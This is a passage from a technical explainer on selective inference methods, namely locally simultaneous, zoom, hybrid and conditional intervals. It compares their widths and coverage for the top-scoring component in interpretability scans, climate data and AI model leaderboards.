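When ten features in a scan of a million score far above the rest, the Bonferroni correction widens the top feature's interval to allow for all million, although the other 999,990 had no realistic chance of being selected. Locally simultaneous inference and the zoom correction use the observed scores to leave such candidates out. In this example they roughly halve the interval's width, but only if the other features score more than 20 standard errors lower. Hybrid inference also adapts to the scores, by conditioning within a preliminary simultaneous interval. These methods keep the guarantee of unconditional selective coverage, but for most of them it applies only to a selection rule that the researcher declares in advance.

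### How locally simultaneous inference works

Zrnic and Fithian begin with the selection rule, for example "report the head with the largest score". Suppose again that every estimate has a standard error of 1, so that all distances are numbers of standard errors. The researcher then proceeds as follows:

1. Split the permitted error $\alpha$ into a small part $\nu$, for finding the plausible winners, and the remaining $\alpha-\nu$, for the interval. Zrnic and Fithian use a tenth for $\nu$, which at $\alpha$ = 0.05 gives 0.005 and 0.045.
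2. Find $q$, the critical value at which intervals for all $m$ candidates hold together with probability $1-\nu$.
3. Keep every candidate that the rule would select in at least one dataset whose estimates all lie within $2q$ of the observed ones.
4. Find the critical value at which intervals for the kept candidates hold together with probability $1-(\alpha-\nu)$, and use it for the winner.

The distance in step 3 is $2q$ because it has two parts. The true effects plausibly lie within $q$ of the observed estimates, and another dataset with the same true effects would plausibly give estimates within $q$ of those. A rival can therefore rise by $2q$ while the winner falls by $2q$, so a rival could have won if it trails by no more than $4q$. The plausible set is

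$$\hat G=\{j:\ \hat\theta_j\ \ge\ \hat\theta_{\hat J}-4q\}.$$

If the rule is to report every component that scores above a fixed threshold $T$, only the candidate's estimate can vary. The plausible set then contains every component that scores above $T-2q$, and the intervals for all the reported components hold simultaneously.

With the Bonferroni correction, the critical value in step 4 depends only on how many candidates remain. A researcher who uses the max-t correction can take both critical values from the same simulated errors, using the largest error over all candidates in step 2 and the largest over the remaining ones in step 4.

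### Why the data may choose the candidates

Using the data to choose which candidates to correct for is generally unsafe, as when a researcher corrects only for the heads in the layer that looks most interesting. It is safe here because the plausible set is large enough to contain a set that does not depend on the data.

Let $G$ contain every candidate whose true effect lies within $2q$ of the largest true effect. $G$ is unknown, but it is the same in every repetition of the study. Suppose that every estimate is within $q$ of its true value, which has probability at least $1-\nu$. Then the winner is in $G$, because a candidate whose true effect is more than $2q$ below the largest cannot have the largest estimate when each error is at most $q$. Every member of $G$ is also in $\hat G$, because errors of that size add at most another $2q$ to its distance from the top.

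Write $c(G)$ for the critical value that covers all of $G$ with probability $1-(\alpha-\nu)$. Since $\hat G$ contains $G$, the researcher's critical value $c(\hat G)$ is at least as large. The winner's interval can therefore miss only if some error exceeds $q$ or some member of $G$ has an error above $c(G)$:

$$P(\text{winner's interval misses})\ \le\ \underbrace{\nu}_{\text{some error exceeds }q}+\underbrace{(\alpha-\nu)}_{\text{some error in }G\text{ exceeds }c(G)}=\alpha .$$

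If no candidate drops out, setting aside $\nu$ for the search makes the interval slightly wider than the ordinary simultaneous one. For a million components, the Bonferroni critical value rises from 5.45 to 5.47. Zrnic and Fithian avoid this widening with a refined version that uses the smaller of two critical values, the local one at level $\alpha-\nu$ and the full one at level $\alpha$, so the interval is never wider than the full simultaneous one. Taking the smaller value is valid because whenever all the errors are below the full critical value at level $\alpha$, they are also below $q$, so the full correction already includes the cases that $\nu$ was meant to cover. With Bonferroni and $\nu$ at a tenth of $\alpha$, the refined interval becomes narrower than the full one once more than 10% of the candidates have dropped out.

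The researcher has to choose $\nu$ before seeing the scores, but the choice matters little. With a million components, raising $\nu$ from 0.005 to 0.025 excludes a component once it is 22.3 standard errors behind the winner, instead of 23.4. If ten candidates remain, their critical value rises from 2.84 to 3.02.

### How far behind a component must be

For a million components and $\nu$ = 0.005, $q$ is 5.85, so a component drops out only if it trails the winner by more than 23.4 standard errors. The next table gives the winner's critical value for different numbers of remaining candidates. The last column gives the number of prompts needed to match the full correction's interval width, as a share of the number the full correction requires.

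| Candidates kept | Critical value | Prompts for equal width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 10 | 2.84 | 27% |
| 100 | 3.51 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 4.08 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 4.59 | 71% |
| 100,000 | 5.05 | 86% |
| 1 million | 5.45 | 100% |

Interval width grows slowly with the number of candidates, which makes the full correction practical but also limits how much removing candidates can narrow the interval. Discarding 900,000 of a million features narrows it by only 7%, and halving the width requires discarding nearly all of them.

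A given gap spans more standard errors as the number of prompts grows. If a component's average score lies $g$ per-prompt standard deviations below the winner's, it drops out of the correction after about $(23.4/g)^2$ prompts. That takes about 680 prompts for a gap of 0.9 standard deviations (0.45 nats in the running example), 137 for a gap of 2, and about 55,000 for a gap of 0.1.

These figures refer to the gap between the estimates. Suppose ten features have true effects 0.9 standard deviations above those of the other 999,990. With 680 prompts, tens of thousands of the weaker features still enter the plausible set by chance, and the critical value stays near 4.9. With about 900 prompts, almost all of the weaker features drop out and the critical value falls to 2.84.

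For the 1,024 heads of the running example, the required gap is 18.3 standard errors, or 0.91 nats with 100 prompts. If five heads have effects 1.2 nats above all the others, the others drop out of the plausible set, and the half-width falls from 0.20 to 0.13 nats. If the effects are spread evenly over half a nat, every head stays in the set. Discarding the lower half of the heads would then take about 1,300 prompts and lower the critical value only from 4.06 to 3.92. The local correction therefore suits tasks that depend on a few dominant heads, and has almost no effect when many heads contribute similar amounts.

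Components with different standard errors need a more general condition. If $s_j$ is the standard error of component $j$, it stays in the plausible set when

$$\hat\theta_j+2q\,s_j\ \ge\ \max_i\,(\hat\theta_i-2q\,s_i).$$

A component whose score hardly varies across prompts can be excluded from the correction when its score is below the selected component's by about half the usual gap, since only the selected component's estimate can move much. This rule is only as reliable as the standard errors, which can be far too small for rarely active features.

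The method does not require normal errors. For scores between 0 and 1, Zrnic and Fithian use an inequality such as Hoeffding's to form the plausible set, then correct any valid interval for the number of components left. With a million components and 10,000 prompts, Hoeffding's inequality removes components that trail the top one by more than 0.126. The normal calculation gives a threshold of 0.117 when the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.023 when it is 0.1.

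### Thresholds, circuits and directions

Reporting everything above a threshold can require fewer prompts than reporting the winner, because plausible features extend only $2q$ below the threshold, instead of $4q$ below the winner. Suppose a researcher decides in advance to report every feature among a million that scores above 17 standard errors. Only features above 5.3 count as plausible, and a feature with no effect reaches that score about once in 18 million cases. If ten features exceed the threshold and the rest have no effect, the intervals for all ten have a critical value of about 2.84. An effect of 0.9 standard deviations reaches a score of 17 with about 360 prompts.

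The same idea gives a valid interval when a researcher combines the strongest heads into a circuit and measures it on the same prompts used to select them. Correcting for every possible circuit of eight heads out of 1,024 would require a critical value of about 9.5. Zrnic and Fithian study a regression with the same structure, where the analyst keeps the $k$ predictors most strongly associated with the response. They show that the plausible models are all the sets of $k$ predictors drawn from those whose association is within $4q$ of the $k$th strongest. If twelve heads meet this condition for $k$ = 8, there are 495 plausible circuits, and the critical value for the selected one is 3.9. If 100 heads meet it, there are 186 billion plausible circuits, and the critical value is 7.3.

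Selection by the lasso is harder because the plausible models have no simple description. As in the conditional method, each combination of selected predictors and signs corresponds to a polyhedron of datasets. Zrnic and Fithian's algorithm starts from the polyhedron that contains the observed data and moves to neighbouring ones until it has covered the whole plausible region. In their simulated examples, the plausible models typically included every strong predictor, no irrelevant ones and any subset of the weak ones. With $p$ predictors there are up to $3^p$ combinations, so Zrnic and Fithian suggest setting a limit on the search and using the full PoSI correction if the search reaches it.

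When a search covers every direction in a layer, Scheffé's method corrects for all of them, while the local method corrects only for those at a small angle to the selected one. The angle shrinks as the signal grows. In 4,096 dimensions, correcting for all directions gives a critical value of 65.2. If the plausible datasets form a ball around the observed one, the local method helps only when the most significant difference exceeds about 132 standard errors, roughly twice what noise alone produces. At 1,000 standard errors, its critical value is about 10, still nearly twice the value for a million features from a published dictionary. Zrnic and Fithian show that if the errors have unequal variances or are correlated, the distribution conditional on the selected direction almost never identifies the effect, and the interval is infinite.

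### The zoom correction

Zrnic and Fithian later designed the zoom correction specifically for the component with the largest estimate. It does not divide the error budget, and it gives the ordinary interval, with a critical value of 1.96, when that estimate is far above the others.

The method starts from a test of a complete list of true effects $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$. Let $\Delta_j$ be the distance from $\theta_j$ up to the largest true effect. The test accepts the list if every estimate lies within $\max(r,\Delta_j/2)$ of its true value. A candidate near the top gets a range of $r$ on each side, and a candidate far below gets a wider one. The active radius $r$ is the smallest value that keeps the probability of rejecting a correct list at or below $\alpha$. With a Bonferroni bound and normal errors, it solves

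$$\sum_{j=1}^m S\big(\max\{r,\Delta_j/2\}\big)=\alpha,\qquad S(z)=2\,(1-\Phi(z)).$$

Candidates with $\Delta_j$ above $2r$ are inactive. They can safely have wide ranges because even an estimate at the upper limit is only halfway from the candidate's true value to the best candidate's, which is too low to be selected while the best candidate's estimate stays within $r$ of its true value. Estimates rarely fall outside such wide ranges, so inactive candidates use little of the error budget and leave nearly all of it for the candidates near the top.

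The accepted lists form a simultaneous confidence region for all the effects. The winner's interval runs from the smallest to the largest value that its effect takes in any accepted list. The researcher cannot search every list, but has to check only one for each proposed value $t$ of the winner's effect. In that list, the winner's effect is $t$. Each rival whose estimate is below $t$ gets the value $\tfrac23\hat\theta_j+\tfrac13t$, which is as close to $t$ as its estimate allows, and each rival whose estimate is above $t$ gets the value $t$.

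Write $D_j$ for the distance from the winner's estimate down to the estimate of candidate $j$. The interval extends $r_l$ below the winner's estimate and $r_u$ above it, where

$$\sum_{j=1}^m S\Big(\max\Big\{r_l,\frac{D_j-r_l}{3}\Big\}\Big)=\alpha,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^m S\Big(\max\Big\{r_u,\frac{D_j+r_u}{3}\Big\}\Big)=\alpha .$$

The interval extends at least as far below the estimate as above it, as expected, because the winner's curse pushes the estimate upwards. If the full Bonferroni critical value is $c$, the upper end starts to move inwards when the most distant candidate trails by more than $2c$, and the lower end when it trails by more than $4c$. For a million components, these distances are 10.9 and 21.8 standard errors.

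The next table gives the solutions to both equations for a million components, with ten tied at the top and all the others the same distance below them.

| Gap to the other components | Zoom, below | Zoom, above | Locally simultaneous, each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.45 | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| 12 | 5.45 | 4.35 | 5.45 |
| 14 | 5.45 | 2.94 | 5.45 |
| 22 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 5.45 |
| 24 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 2.84 |

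The lower end jumps because its equation can have several solutions, and the largest one sets the end of the interval. From a gap of about 19.7, the equation also has solutions near 3, but the largest remains 5.45 until the gap passes 21.8. Between those gaps, the test accepts two separate ranges of values, and an interval has to include both. For components that trail by 0.9 per-prompt standard deviations, the lower end improves after about 590 prompts, compared with 680 for the local method, and the upper end begins to improve after about 150.

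Real scores trail by different amounts, and Zrnic and Fithian give a simple procedure for that case. To find the lower end, the researcher takes the following steps:

1. Calculate the Bonferroni critical value $r$ for the candidates and error budget that remain, beginning with all $m$ candidates and $\alpha$.
2. Find the remaining candidate that trails the winner by the largest distance $D$. If $D$ is at most $4r$, stop and use $r$.
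3. Otherwise remove that candidate, subtract $S((D-r)/3)$ from the budget, and return to step 1.

Removing a feature that trails by 24 standard errors uses a probability of at most about 0.6 billionths, so removing a million of them uses less than 0.001 of the 0.05. The procedure for the upper end compares $D$ with $2r$ and subtracts $S((D+1.96)/3)$. It gives slightly wider intervals than the exact equations but remains valid under any correlation between the errors. A researcher who knows the joint distribution of the errors can instead find the active radius by simulation and test a grid of values for $t$, which works better when the errors are strongly correlated.

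The method also extends to the top $k$ components. The researcher measures every gap from the $k$th-highest estimate and solves the equation for the lower end, which gives one critical value for all $k$ intervals. If ten features lead and the others trail the tenth by 22 standard errors, all ten intervals use a critical value of 2.81, the same as for the winner alone.

The winner's interval also covers the largest true effect in the family, even if that effect belongs to a different component. If the researcher lists every candidate within $2r_l$ of the winner's estimate, the list contains the component with the largest true effect with at least 95% probability. In the example with ten leading features, this distance is 5.6 standard errors, compared with 10.9 for the Bonferroni correction.

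These equations assume that every candidate has the same error bound. Zrnic and Fithian also give a version for unequal variances, in which each component's range is proportional to its standard error. This version requires a longer search because the researcher has to consider which component might truly be the best, as well as the winner's possible effects.

### Hybrid inference

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2018) combines simultaneous and conditional inference differently. The method starts with a simultaneous interval that misses with a small probability $\beta$, then conditions on both the component having been selected and its true effect lying in this interval. By default, $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$, or 0.005 when $\alpha$ is 0.05.

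Let $x$ be the runner-up's estimate and $c_\beta$ the critical value of the preliminary interval. For a winner with true effect $\theta$ and independent errors, the estimate now follows a normal distribution restricted to the range

$$\big[\max\{x,\ \theta-c_\beta\},\ \ \theta+c_\beta\big].$$

The plain conditional method has no upper limit, which is why a near-tie makes its interval so long. With the limit, the condition rules out any effect more than $c_\beta$ below the estimate, so the hybrid interval always lies inside the preliminary one.

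The researcher computes the endpoints as in the conditional method but leaves 2.26% in each tail instead of 2.5%. When the preliminary interval contains the true value, the final interval does too with probability 0.95/0.995, or 95.48%. Since the preliminary interval contains the true value with probability at least 0.995, the overall coverage is at least 95%. When one component is far ahead of the rest, the final interval extends at most 2.0025 standard errors on each side.

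For a million components, $c_\beta$ is 5.85. If the winner leads by 0.1 standard errors, the hybrid interval extends 5.84 standard errors below the estimate and 1.12 above it. Its width is 7.0, compared with 38 for the conditional interval and 10.9 for Bonferroni. The hybrid interval's upper end is lower than Bonferroni's because the conditional calculation corrects for the upward bias in the winner's estimate when its lead is small.

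The method's weakness is that $c_\beta$ depends on every candidate in the family. If the scan had covered only ten features, with the same lead of 0.1, $c_\beta$ would have been 3.48 and the hybrid interval 4.6 wide. Adding 999,990 features that could never be selected raises the width to 7.0, although they contribute nothing to the winner's curse. As the number of irrelevant candidates grows without bound, so does $c_\beta$, and the hybrid interval approaches the plain conditional one. Zrnic and Fithian suggest using the zoom correction for the preliminary interval, an idea they credit to Isaiah Andrews. The preliminary interval would then depend mainly on the candidates near the top.

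Hybrid inference also requires approximately normal estimates with a known or well-estimated covariance matrix. Andrews and colleagues prove that the method remains valid in large samples when the researcher estimates the covariances, even if the best candidates are nearly tied. In their two-treatment example, however, coverage when the worse treatment wins falls towards zero as the difference between the treatments grows.

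### Intervals that hold for all selected components

In *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters*, Benjamini, Hechtlinger and Stark (2019) construct intervals using the selection rule but not the observed gaps. These intervals are "simultaneous over the selected", meaning there is a 95% probability that every reported component's interval contains its true value. The researcher can focus on any of those components without further correction.

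For the $k$ highest of $m$ estimates, they correct the lower ends for $m$ candidates and the upper ends for only $k$. With the error divided equally between the two sides, the interval for a selected component runs from

$$\hat\theta_j-\Phi^{-1}\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2m}\Big)\quad\text{to}\quad \hat\theta_j+\Phi^{-1}\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2k}\Big).$$

The lower end needs the full correction because any of the $m$ candidates could be selected because its estimate is too high. The upper end is too low only when the estimate is too low, which also makes the component less likely to be selected. The probability that both happen is therefore at most the probability of selection times the probability that the upper end is too low. The selection probabilities add up to $k$, so the total error on the upper side is at most what it would be for $k$ components chosen in advance. For the best of a million,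 the interval extends 5.45 below the estimate and 1.96 above it.

The argument for the upper end requires independent estimates. If a head's estimate is too low because the sample contains unusual prompts, the other heads' estimates may be too low for the same reason, and that head's estimate may still be the largest. An ordinary scan measures all the heads in a network on the same prompts, so the argument does not apply to it. Benjamini and colleagues prove an exception for two estimates whose errors are symmetric and interchangeable. The ordinary interval for the larger estimate then has the right coverage even when the errors are correlated.

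The following table compares the methods for a million components with independent normal errors. Each entry shows how far the interval extends below and above the winner's estimate. In the second and third columns, the winner's estimate is 0.1 standard errors above the runner-up's.

| Method | Ten contenders, the rest 24 behind | A million near-ties | One leader, the rest 30 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
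| Bonferroni | 5.45 / 5.45 | 5.45 / 5.45 | 5.45 / 5.45 |
| Locally simultaneous | 2.84 / 2.84 | 5.45 / 5.45 | 2.00 / 2.00 |
| Zoom | 2.81 / 2.81 | 5.45 / 5.45 | 1.96 / 1.96 |
| Hybrid | 5.84 / 1.12 | 5.84 / 1.12 | 2.00 / 2.00 |
| Simultaneous over the selected | 5.45 / 1.96 | 5.45 / 1.96 | 5.45 / 1.96 |
| Conditional | 36.9 / 1.05 | 36.9 / 1.05 | 1.96 / 1.96 |

The local and zoom corrections work best when a few components stand out from the rest, even if those few are nearly tied. When all the components are close, these corrections give no improvement over Bonferroni, and the hybrid interval is the narrowest. However, the hybrid method requires the correlations between the winner's error and the other components' errors, which the Bonferroni versions of the local and zoom corrections don't need. Zrnic and Fithian consider combining the shorter upper end with the local method a promising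 direction for further work.

### What happens if the researcher departs from the rule

Unlike full simultaneous intervals, the local method does not protect against every selection rule, because the plausible set depends on the rule. Zrnic and Fithian state that the researcher must specify the rule in advance and that full simultaneous inference is more robust to data manipulation that readers cannot see.

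The method can fail badly without a fixed rule for choosing which feature to report. Suppose one feature has a true effect 27.9 standard errors above those of 999,999 others, and its own estimate happens to be exact. Another feature stays in the plausible set only if its estimate is at most 23.4 standard errors below the winner's, which requires that estimate to be at least 4.5 standard errors too high. On average, three or four features meet this condition. The local critical value is then about 2.6, which is valid for the winner. But if the researcher finds the winner uninteresting and reports the runner-up with the same critical value, the interval misses the true effect, because the runner-up's estimate is at least 4.5 standard errors too high.

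The researcher can keep some freedom by declaring a broader rule in advance. For example, a plan to calculate intervals for every feature above 17 standard errors can give intervals that all cover their true values at once with the stated probability, so the researcher may report whichever of those features seems most interesting. The plan has to fix the metric, the threshold and the prompts. The guarantee would not cover a feature that scored 12 if the researcher later decided to report it.

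The zoom correction preserves more of the original protection because its confidence region covers the effects of all the candidates at once. A researcher can therefore take an interval for any component from this region, for any reason, including one that emerged only after looking at the data. Zrnic and Fithian give a formula for a component that trails the winner by $D$. In the example where ten features lead and $r_l=r_u$ = 2.81, it simplifies for gaps up to 5.6 to

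$$\big[\hat\theta_j-D-2.81,\ \ \hat\theta_j+2.81\big].$$

A feature that trails the winner by one standard error has an interval 6.6 standard errors wide, compared with 5.6 for the winner and 10.9 under Bonferroni. At a gap of about 5.3 standard errors, the interval is as wide as Bonferroni's. Features further down the ranking still get valid intervals, but very wide ones. In the example with the misleading runner-up, the interval would contain the true effect but be about 33 standard errors wide, three times as wide as the Bonferroni interval.

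The zoom correction remains valid under any selection rule within the original family, but it narrows the intervals only for components near the top of the ranking. A researcher who expects to report the top-ranked component or one close to it loses little by using it. One who may want to discuss a component from the middle of the ranking should choose the full simultaneous correction before the scan, because neither guarantee covers switching corrections after seeing the zoom intervals.

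## What simulations and other real datasets show about interval widths

In simulations and real datasets, conditional intervals were usually narrowest when one candidate was far ahead, and often widest when several were close. Simultaneous intervals had the same width in both cases, though the local and zoom corrections narrowed them when most candidates were far behind. Hybrid intervals were often as narrow as any, but they require approximately normal errors with known or well-estimated correlations.

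### Winners on sharp and flat peaks

Zrnic and Fithian tested locally simultaneous inference on a row of candidates whose true effects fall away from the middle:

$$\mu_i \propto -\Big|\,i-\frac{m+1}{2}\Big|^{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = 0.5,\ 1,\ 2 \text{ or } 4 .$$

The peak is sharp when the exponent is small and flattens as the exponent grows. With ten candidates, the best and worst effects differed by 10, 30 or 50 standard errors. Zrnic and Fithian then extended the row to 100 and 1,000 candidates without rescaling it, so every added candidate was even further from the top. For each setting, they simulated 100 datasets with independent normal errors and recorded the widths of 90% intervals for the largest estimate.

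The simultaneous intervals widened as candidates were added, even though the new candidates had almost no chance of being selected. The local intervals hardly changed. The next table shows why. It gives the widths, in standard errors, that each method's formula produces for typical datasets from four of the settings. An ordinary 90% interval is 3.3 standard errors wide.

| Peak and spread | Simultaneous, 10 candidates | Local, 10 candidates | Simultaneous, 1,000 candidates | Local, 1,000 candidates |
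|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Sharp, 50 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| Flat, 10 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Flat, 50 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 4.8 |

With ten candidates and a spread of 10, the local method keeps every candidate, because it drops only those more than 13 standard errors below the top one. Its interval is slightly wider than the simultaneous one because Zrnic and Fithian used the simpler version, which reserves a tenth of the allowed error rate for deciding which candidates to keep. With 1,000 candidates, the method keeps between two and about 20.

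The widths of the conditional intervals varied greatly in every setting, and their median grew as the peak flattened. The design contributed to this because all three row lengths are even, so the two middle candidates have the same true effect and no setting has a single clear winner. The estimates for two equal candidates fall within 0.1 standard errors of each other in about 6% of datasets, which makes a 90% conditional interval at least about 30 standard errors wide. The hybrid intervals varied less, and they widened as irrelevant candidates were added to the row.

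Zrnic and Fithian also tried reporting every candidate above a threshold, with errors correlated between neighbours. Conditional intervals were often at least ten times as wide as the others, so the main comparison omits them. Hybrid inference needed a further Bonferroni correction for the number of reported candidates, a correction that ignores the correlation. The simultaneous and local methods could use the correlation directly, and their intervals narrowed as it increased. In a separate example with a time series of 1,000 points, the local band around the points above the threshold was about two-thirds as wide as the full simultaneous band.

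### Coverage when the errors are not normal

A narrow interval is useful only if it covers the true value at its stated rate. To test coverage, Zrnic and Fithian simulated 100 candidates with errors from beta distributions, which are bounded and can be strongly skewed. They applied the conditional and hybrid methods as if the averages were normally distributed. For the simultaneous and local methods, they used intervals that are valid for bounded data at any sample size.

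The conditional and hybrid intervals were much narrower, but their coverage fell further below the 90% target as the peak flattened, and in some settings it was far too low. Their coverage improved with more observations. The simultaneous and local intervals always met the target and usually exceeded it. The local intervals were consistently narrower than the simultaneous ones, especially at sharp peaks, and their widths got closer to those of the conditional intervals as the sample grew.

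The conditional methods in this comparison relied on a normal approximation and the simultaneous ones did not, so part of the gap in coverage may come from the approximation rather than conditioning. Conditioning does make errors in the approximation more damaging after a near-tie. Zrnic and Fithian did not include a bootstrap-calibrated max-t interval, which also relies on a large-sample approximation. The experiment is a reason for caution about conditional intervals for skewed scores, but it does not show that a normal-based simultaneous interval would have kept its coverage.

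### Varying the number of tied winners

In their paper on the zoom correction, Zrnic and Fithian controlled the competition between candidates more directly by giving some of them the same highest true effect and placing all the others a fixed distance below it, either 4 or 8 times the half-width $r$ of the simultaneous interval. They used 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, with errors that were either independent or had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, and again simulated 100 datasets per setting.

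The zoom interval was never wider than the local one, and it was much narrower at the smaller distance. Zrnic and Fithian chose that distance because it is about where the local method is most wasteful. With 1,000 independent candidates, $r$ is 3.88 and the others are 15.5 standard errors below the winners. The local method drops a candidate only if the gap is at least 17.7 standard errors, so it keeps most of them, and its critical value stays at about 3.8. If ten candidates tie at the top, the zoom correction can already discount the rest, and its interval extends only about 2.6 standard errors below the winner's estimate. At the larger distance of 31 standard errors, both methods are left with only the ten winners, and their intervals are almost equally wide.

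Correlation between errors mattered mainly for choosing how to compute the zoom interval. The quick stepwise procedure gave almost the same widths as a search over possible values of the winner's effect when errors were independent, but wider intervals when the correlation was 0.5.

Conditional intervals were again often very wide. Hybrid intervals were generally about as wide as the zoom intervals but became wider with many candidates. Zrnic and Fithian could compute intervals that are simultaneous over the selected only when errors were independent. These intervals compared worst when few candidates tied at the top, because their width depends on the total number of candidates, not on how many are competitive.

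### Climate, leaderboards and polite requests

Both papers apply the methods to global temperature records from 1999 to 2018. Zrnic and Fithian treated the 20 years as independent observations and estimated the mean temperature of the warmest and coldest of 365 days, and of the warmest and coldest of 2,048 grid locations. Neighbouring days have similar temperatures, so many days are nearly as hot as the hottest one. Conditional intervals for the extreme days were so wide that they had to be cut off in the plots. The warmest location is clearly warmer than the others, and the conditional interval was the narrowest there.

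The local correction narrowed the simultaneous intervals, and the zoom correction narrowed them further in all four problems. Zoom and hybrid intervals were similar except for the warmest location, where the zoom interval was somewhat wider. The conditional and hybrid methods had the advantage of using correlations estimated from the previous 20 years of data. This advantage is hard to check because a correlation estimated from 20 observations can have a standard error of more than 0.2. Nobody knows the true mean temperatures, so these data show the intervals' widths but not their coverage.

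Two further examples rank AI models. The first compares image classifiers from the TorchVision software library on the ImageNet test set. The second uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models without knowing which models wrote them. The scores are dependent in ways that are hard to describe, because all the classifiers share one test set and each vote affects two language models. Zrnic and Fithian therefore left out the conditional and hybrid methods and used Bonferroni versions of the rest. Scores from a scan of heads on shared prompts are also dependent, but the researcher can estimate their correlations from the prompts.

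The zoom interval was the narrowest for all four measures of performance. The local method helped for three of them but barely for the models' win rates, where many models were close. Zrnic and Fithian also listed the models that could truly be the best:

| Measure | Models listed, Bonferroni | Models listed, zoom |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, first guess correct | 3 | 3 |
| ImageNet, correct class in top five guesses | 4 | 3 |
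| Chatbot Arena, win rate | 9 | 6 |
| Chatbot Arena, Bradley–Terry score | 2 | 1 |

The Bradley–Terry score is an estimate of a model's strength that allows for the opponents it faced.

In the last example, Zrnic and Fithian looked for which of 21 features of written requests, such as expressions of gratitude or hedging, has the largest effect on how polite readers find them. When they ranked the features by their correlation with politeness, gratitude came first. The local interval was about as wide as the full simultaneous one, and the zoom interval was much narrower. In a regression on all 21 features, indirectness came first by a large margin, and the conditional and zoom intervals were essentially the same as ordinary intervals. The hybrid and local intervals were slightly wider because both methods reserve a tenth of the allowed error probability for their first step. At 90% coverage,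 this widens the intervals by about 3% even when the winner is obvious.

Zrnic and Fithian conclude from these results that hybrid inference is usually the most powerful choice when the estimates are approximately normal with a known covariance, though the zoom correction is often competitive. They know of no other correction for unknown correlations that is as general as the zoom correction.

### The case against widening symmetric intervals

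Perry and colleagues object to symmetric simultaneous intervals because much of their width only compensates for a centre that is too high. They compared these intervals with alternatives in three simulated problems: the largest of many independent estimates, the direction with the largest projection of the data, and the largest coefficient chosen by the lasso.

All their comparisons use randomised selection, in which the researcher adds noise to the estimates and reports the candidate with the highest noisy score. In the first two problems, the widened intervals use algorithmic stability, a method that Zrnic and Michael Jordan proposed in 2023. A selection rule is stable if, for most datasets, the probability of each choice is at most about $e^{\eta}$ times its probability under some rule that ignores the data. An interval that misses a fixed candidate with probability $a$ then misses the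 selected one with probability at most about $e^{\eta}a$, so the researcher widens the interval by dividing the permitted error probability by $e^{\eta}$. Adding more noise makes the choice depend less on the data, which lowers $\eta$ and narrows the interval.

For the first problem, Perry and colleagues used data fission as the alternative, which uses added noise to split one estimate into two pieces of information. The researcher selects on the noisy score $Y+U$, then bases the interval on the distribution of the original estimate $Y$ given that score. The resulting interval has conditional coverage, which is a stronger guarantee than the widened interval offers. Both methods used the same noise and selected the same candidate, so selection does not explain any difference in their widths.

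The data fission intervals were much narrower than the stability-based ones for every number of candidates and every noise level tested. To check whether a better widening method could produce intervals as narrow, Perry and colleagues also computed an ideal widened interval, the narrowest symmetric interval around the selected estimate that has the required coverage. Computing it requires knowing the true effects. With 100 candidates, even this ideal interval was wider on average than the data fission interval at both noise levels tested.

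In the second problem, intervals that condition on the randomised selection were narrower than the stability-based ones in most settings, but the ideal widened interval was narrower than both. Perry and colleagues know of no way to construct it without knowing the truth. For the lasso, they used data thinning, in which an ordinary interval stays valid after selection with added noise. The ideal widened interval was often wider than the thinning interval, depending on the noise and on how many coefficients were large.

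They also proved a lower bound on the error in the centre of a widened interval. If $n$ candidates have equal true effects and the selection noise has a standard deviation of $c$ standard errors, the selected estimate is too high on average by at least

$$\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{1+c^2}-c\big)\sqrt{\log n}$$

standard errors. The bias therefore grows with the number of candidates, while data thinning gives an interval with an unbiased centre and a width that does not depend on $n$.

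### How far that criticism applies to max-t and zoom intervals

The stability-based interval poorly represents simultaneous methods in general. The Bonferroni correction is also valid after randomised selection, because the noise comes from outside the scan. Perry and colleagues did not plot Bonferroni intervals, but they are easy to calculate. The next table gives approximate widths of 95% intervals for the paper's first problem, in which 100 candidates have no effect and the noise has a variance of 3.

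| Interval | Width in standard errors |
|---|---|
| Stability-based | 8.1 |
| Bonferroni | 7.0 |
| Ideal symmetric | 4.9 |
| Data fission | about 4 |

The stability-based interval is narrower than the Bonferroni interval only when the noise's standard deviation exceeds about 2.6 standard errors. Much of the reported disadvantage of widening therefore comes from the particular method, but not all of it, because the data fission interval is much narrower than both the Bonferroni and ideal symmetric intervals.

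However, the noise helps choose which candidate gets the narrow interval. This does no harm here, because all the candidates are equally good. But if one of the 100 had a true effect of 4 standard errors, a noise variance of 3 would cut a researcher's chance of selecting that strongest candidate from about 91% without noise to about 22%.

Adding less noise improves selection but makes data fission less reliable. The method conditions on whether the noise raised or lowered the winner's score, which bounds the estimate on one side. By Kivaranovic and Leeb's theorem, the interval's expected width is then infinite. This hardly matters with a noise variance of 3, because the winner's noise is nearly always large. At the lower variance of 0.33, which Perry and colleagues also tested, small noise values are common, so the average width over 1,000 simulated datasets depends heavily on a few extremely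 wide intervals. Data thinning does not have this problem.

When a researcher reports the actual top scorer and all the effects are equal, a symmetric interval can be only slightly narrower than the Bonferroni interval. With 100 such candidates and no added noise, the ideal symmetric interval is 6.6 standard errors wide and the Bonferroni interval is 7.0. With a million candidates, the widths are 10.6 and 10.9. The remaining ways to narrow the interval are to move its centre, as the hybrid method does, or to use the correlations between the errors, as the max-t correction does.

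The zoom correction is not in the class that Perry and colleagues criticise, because its intervals can be asymmetric. When all the candidates are close, though, it gives the symmetric Bonferroni interval, so the objection about the centre applies. Perry and colleagues also distinguish their result from Goeman and Solari's proof that a simultaneous method can match any conditional one. Their result concerns only symmetric intervals around the selected estimate, while that proof allows procedures of any form.

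*Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) selects the candidate with the smallest randomised p-value, then builds an interval from the distribution of the original p-value given that selection. Its simulations compare four conditional intervals for the winner, so they don't show how conditional methods compare with simultaneous ones.

### Mutual funds and charitable donations

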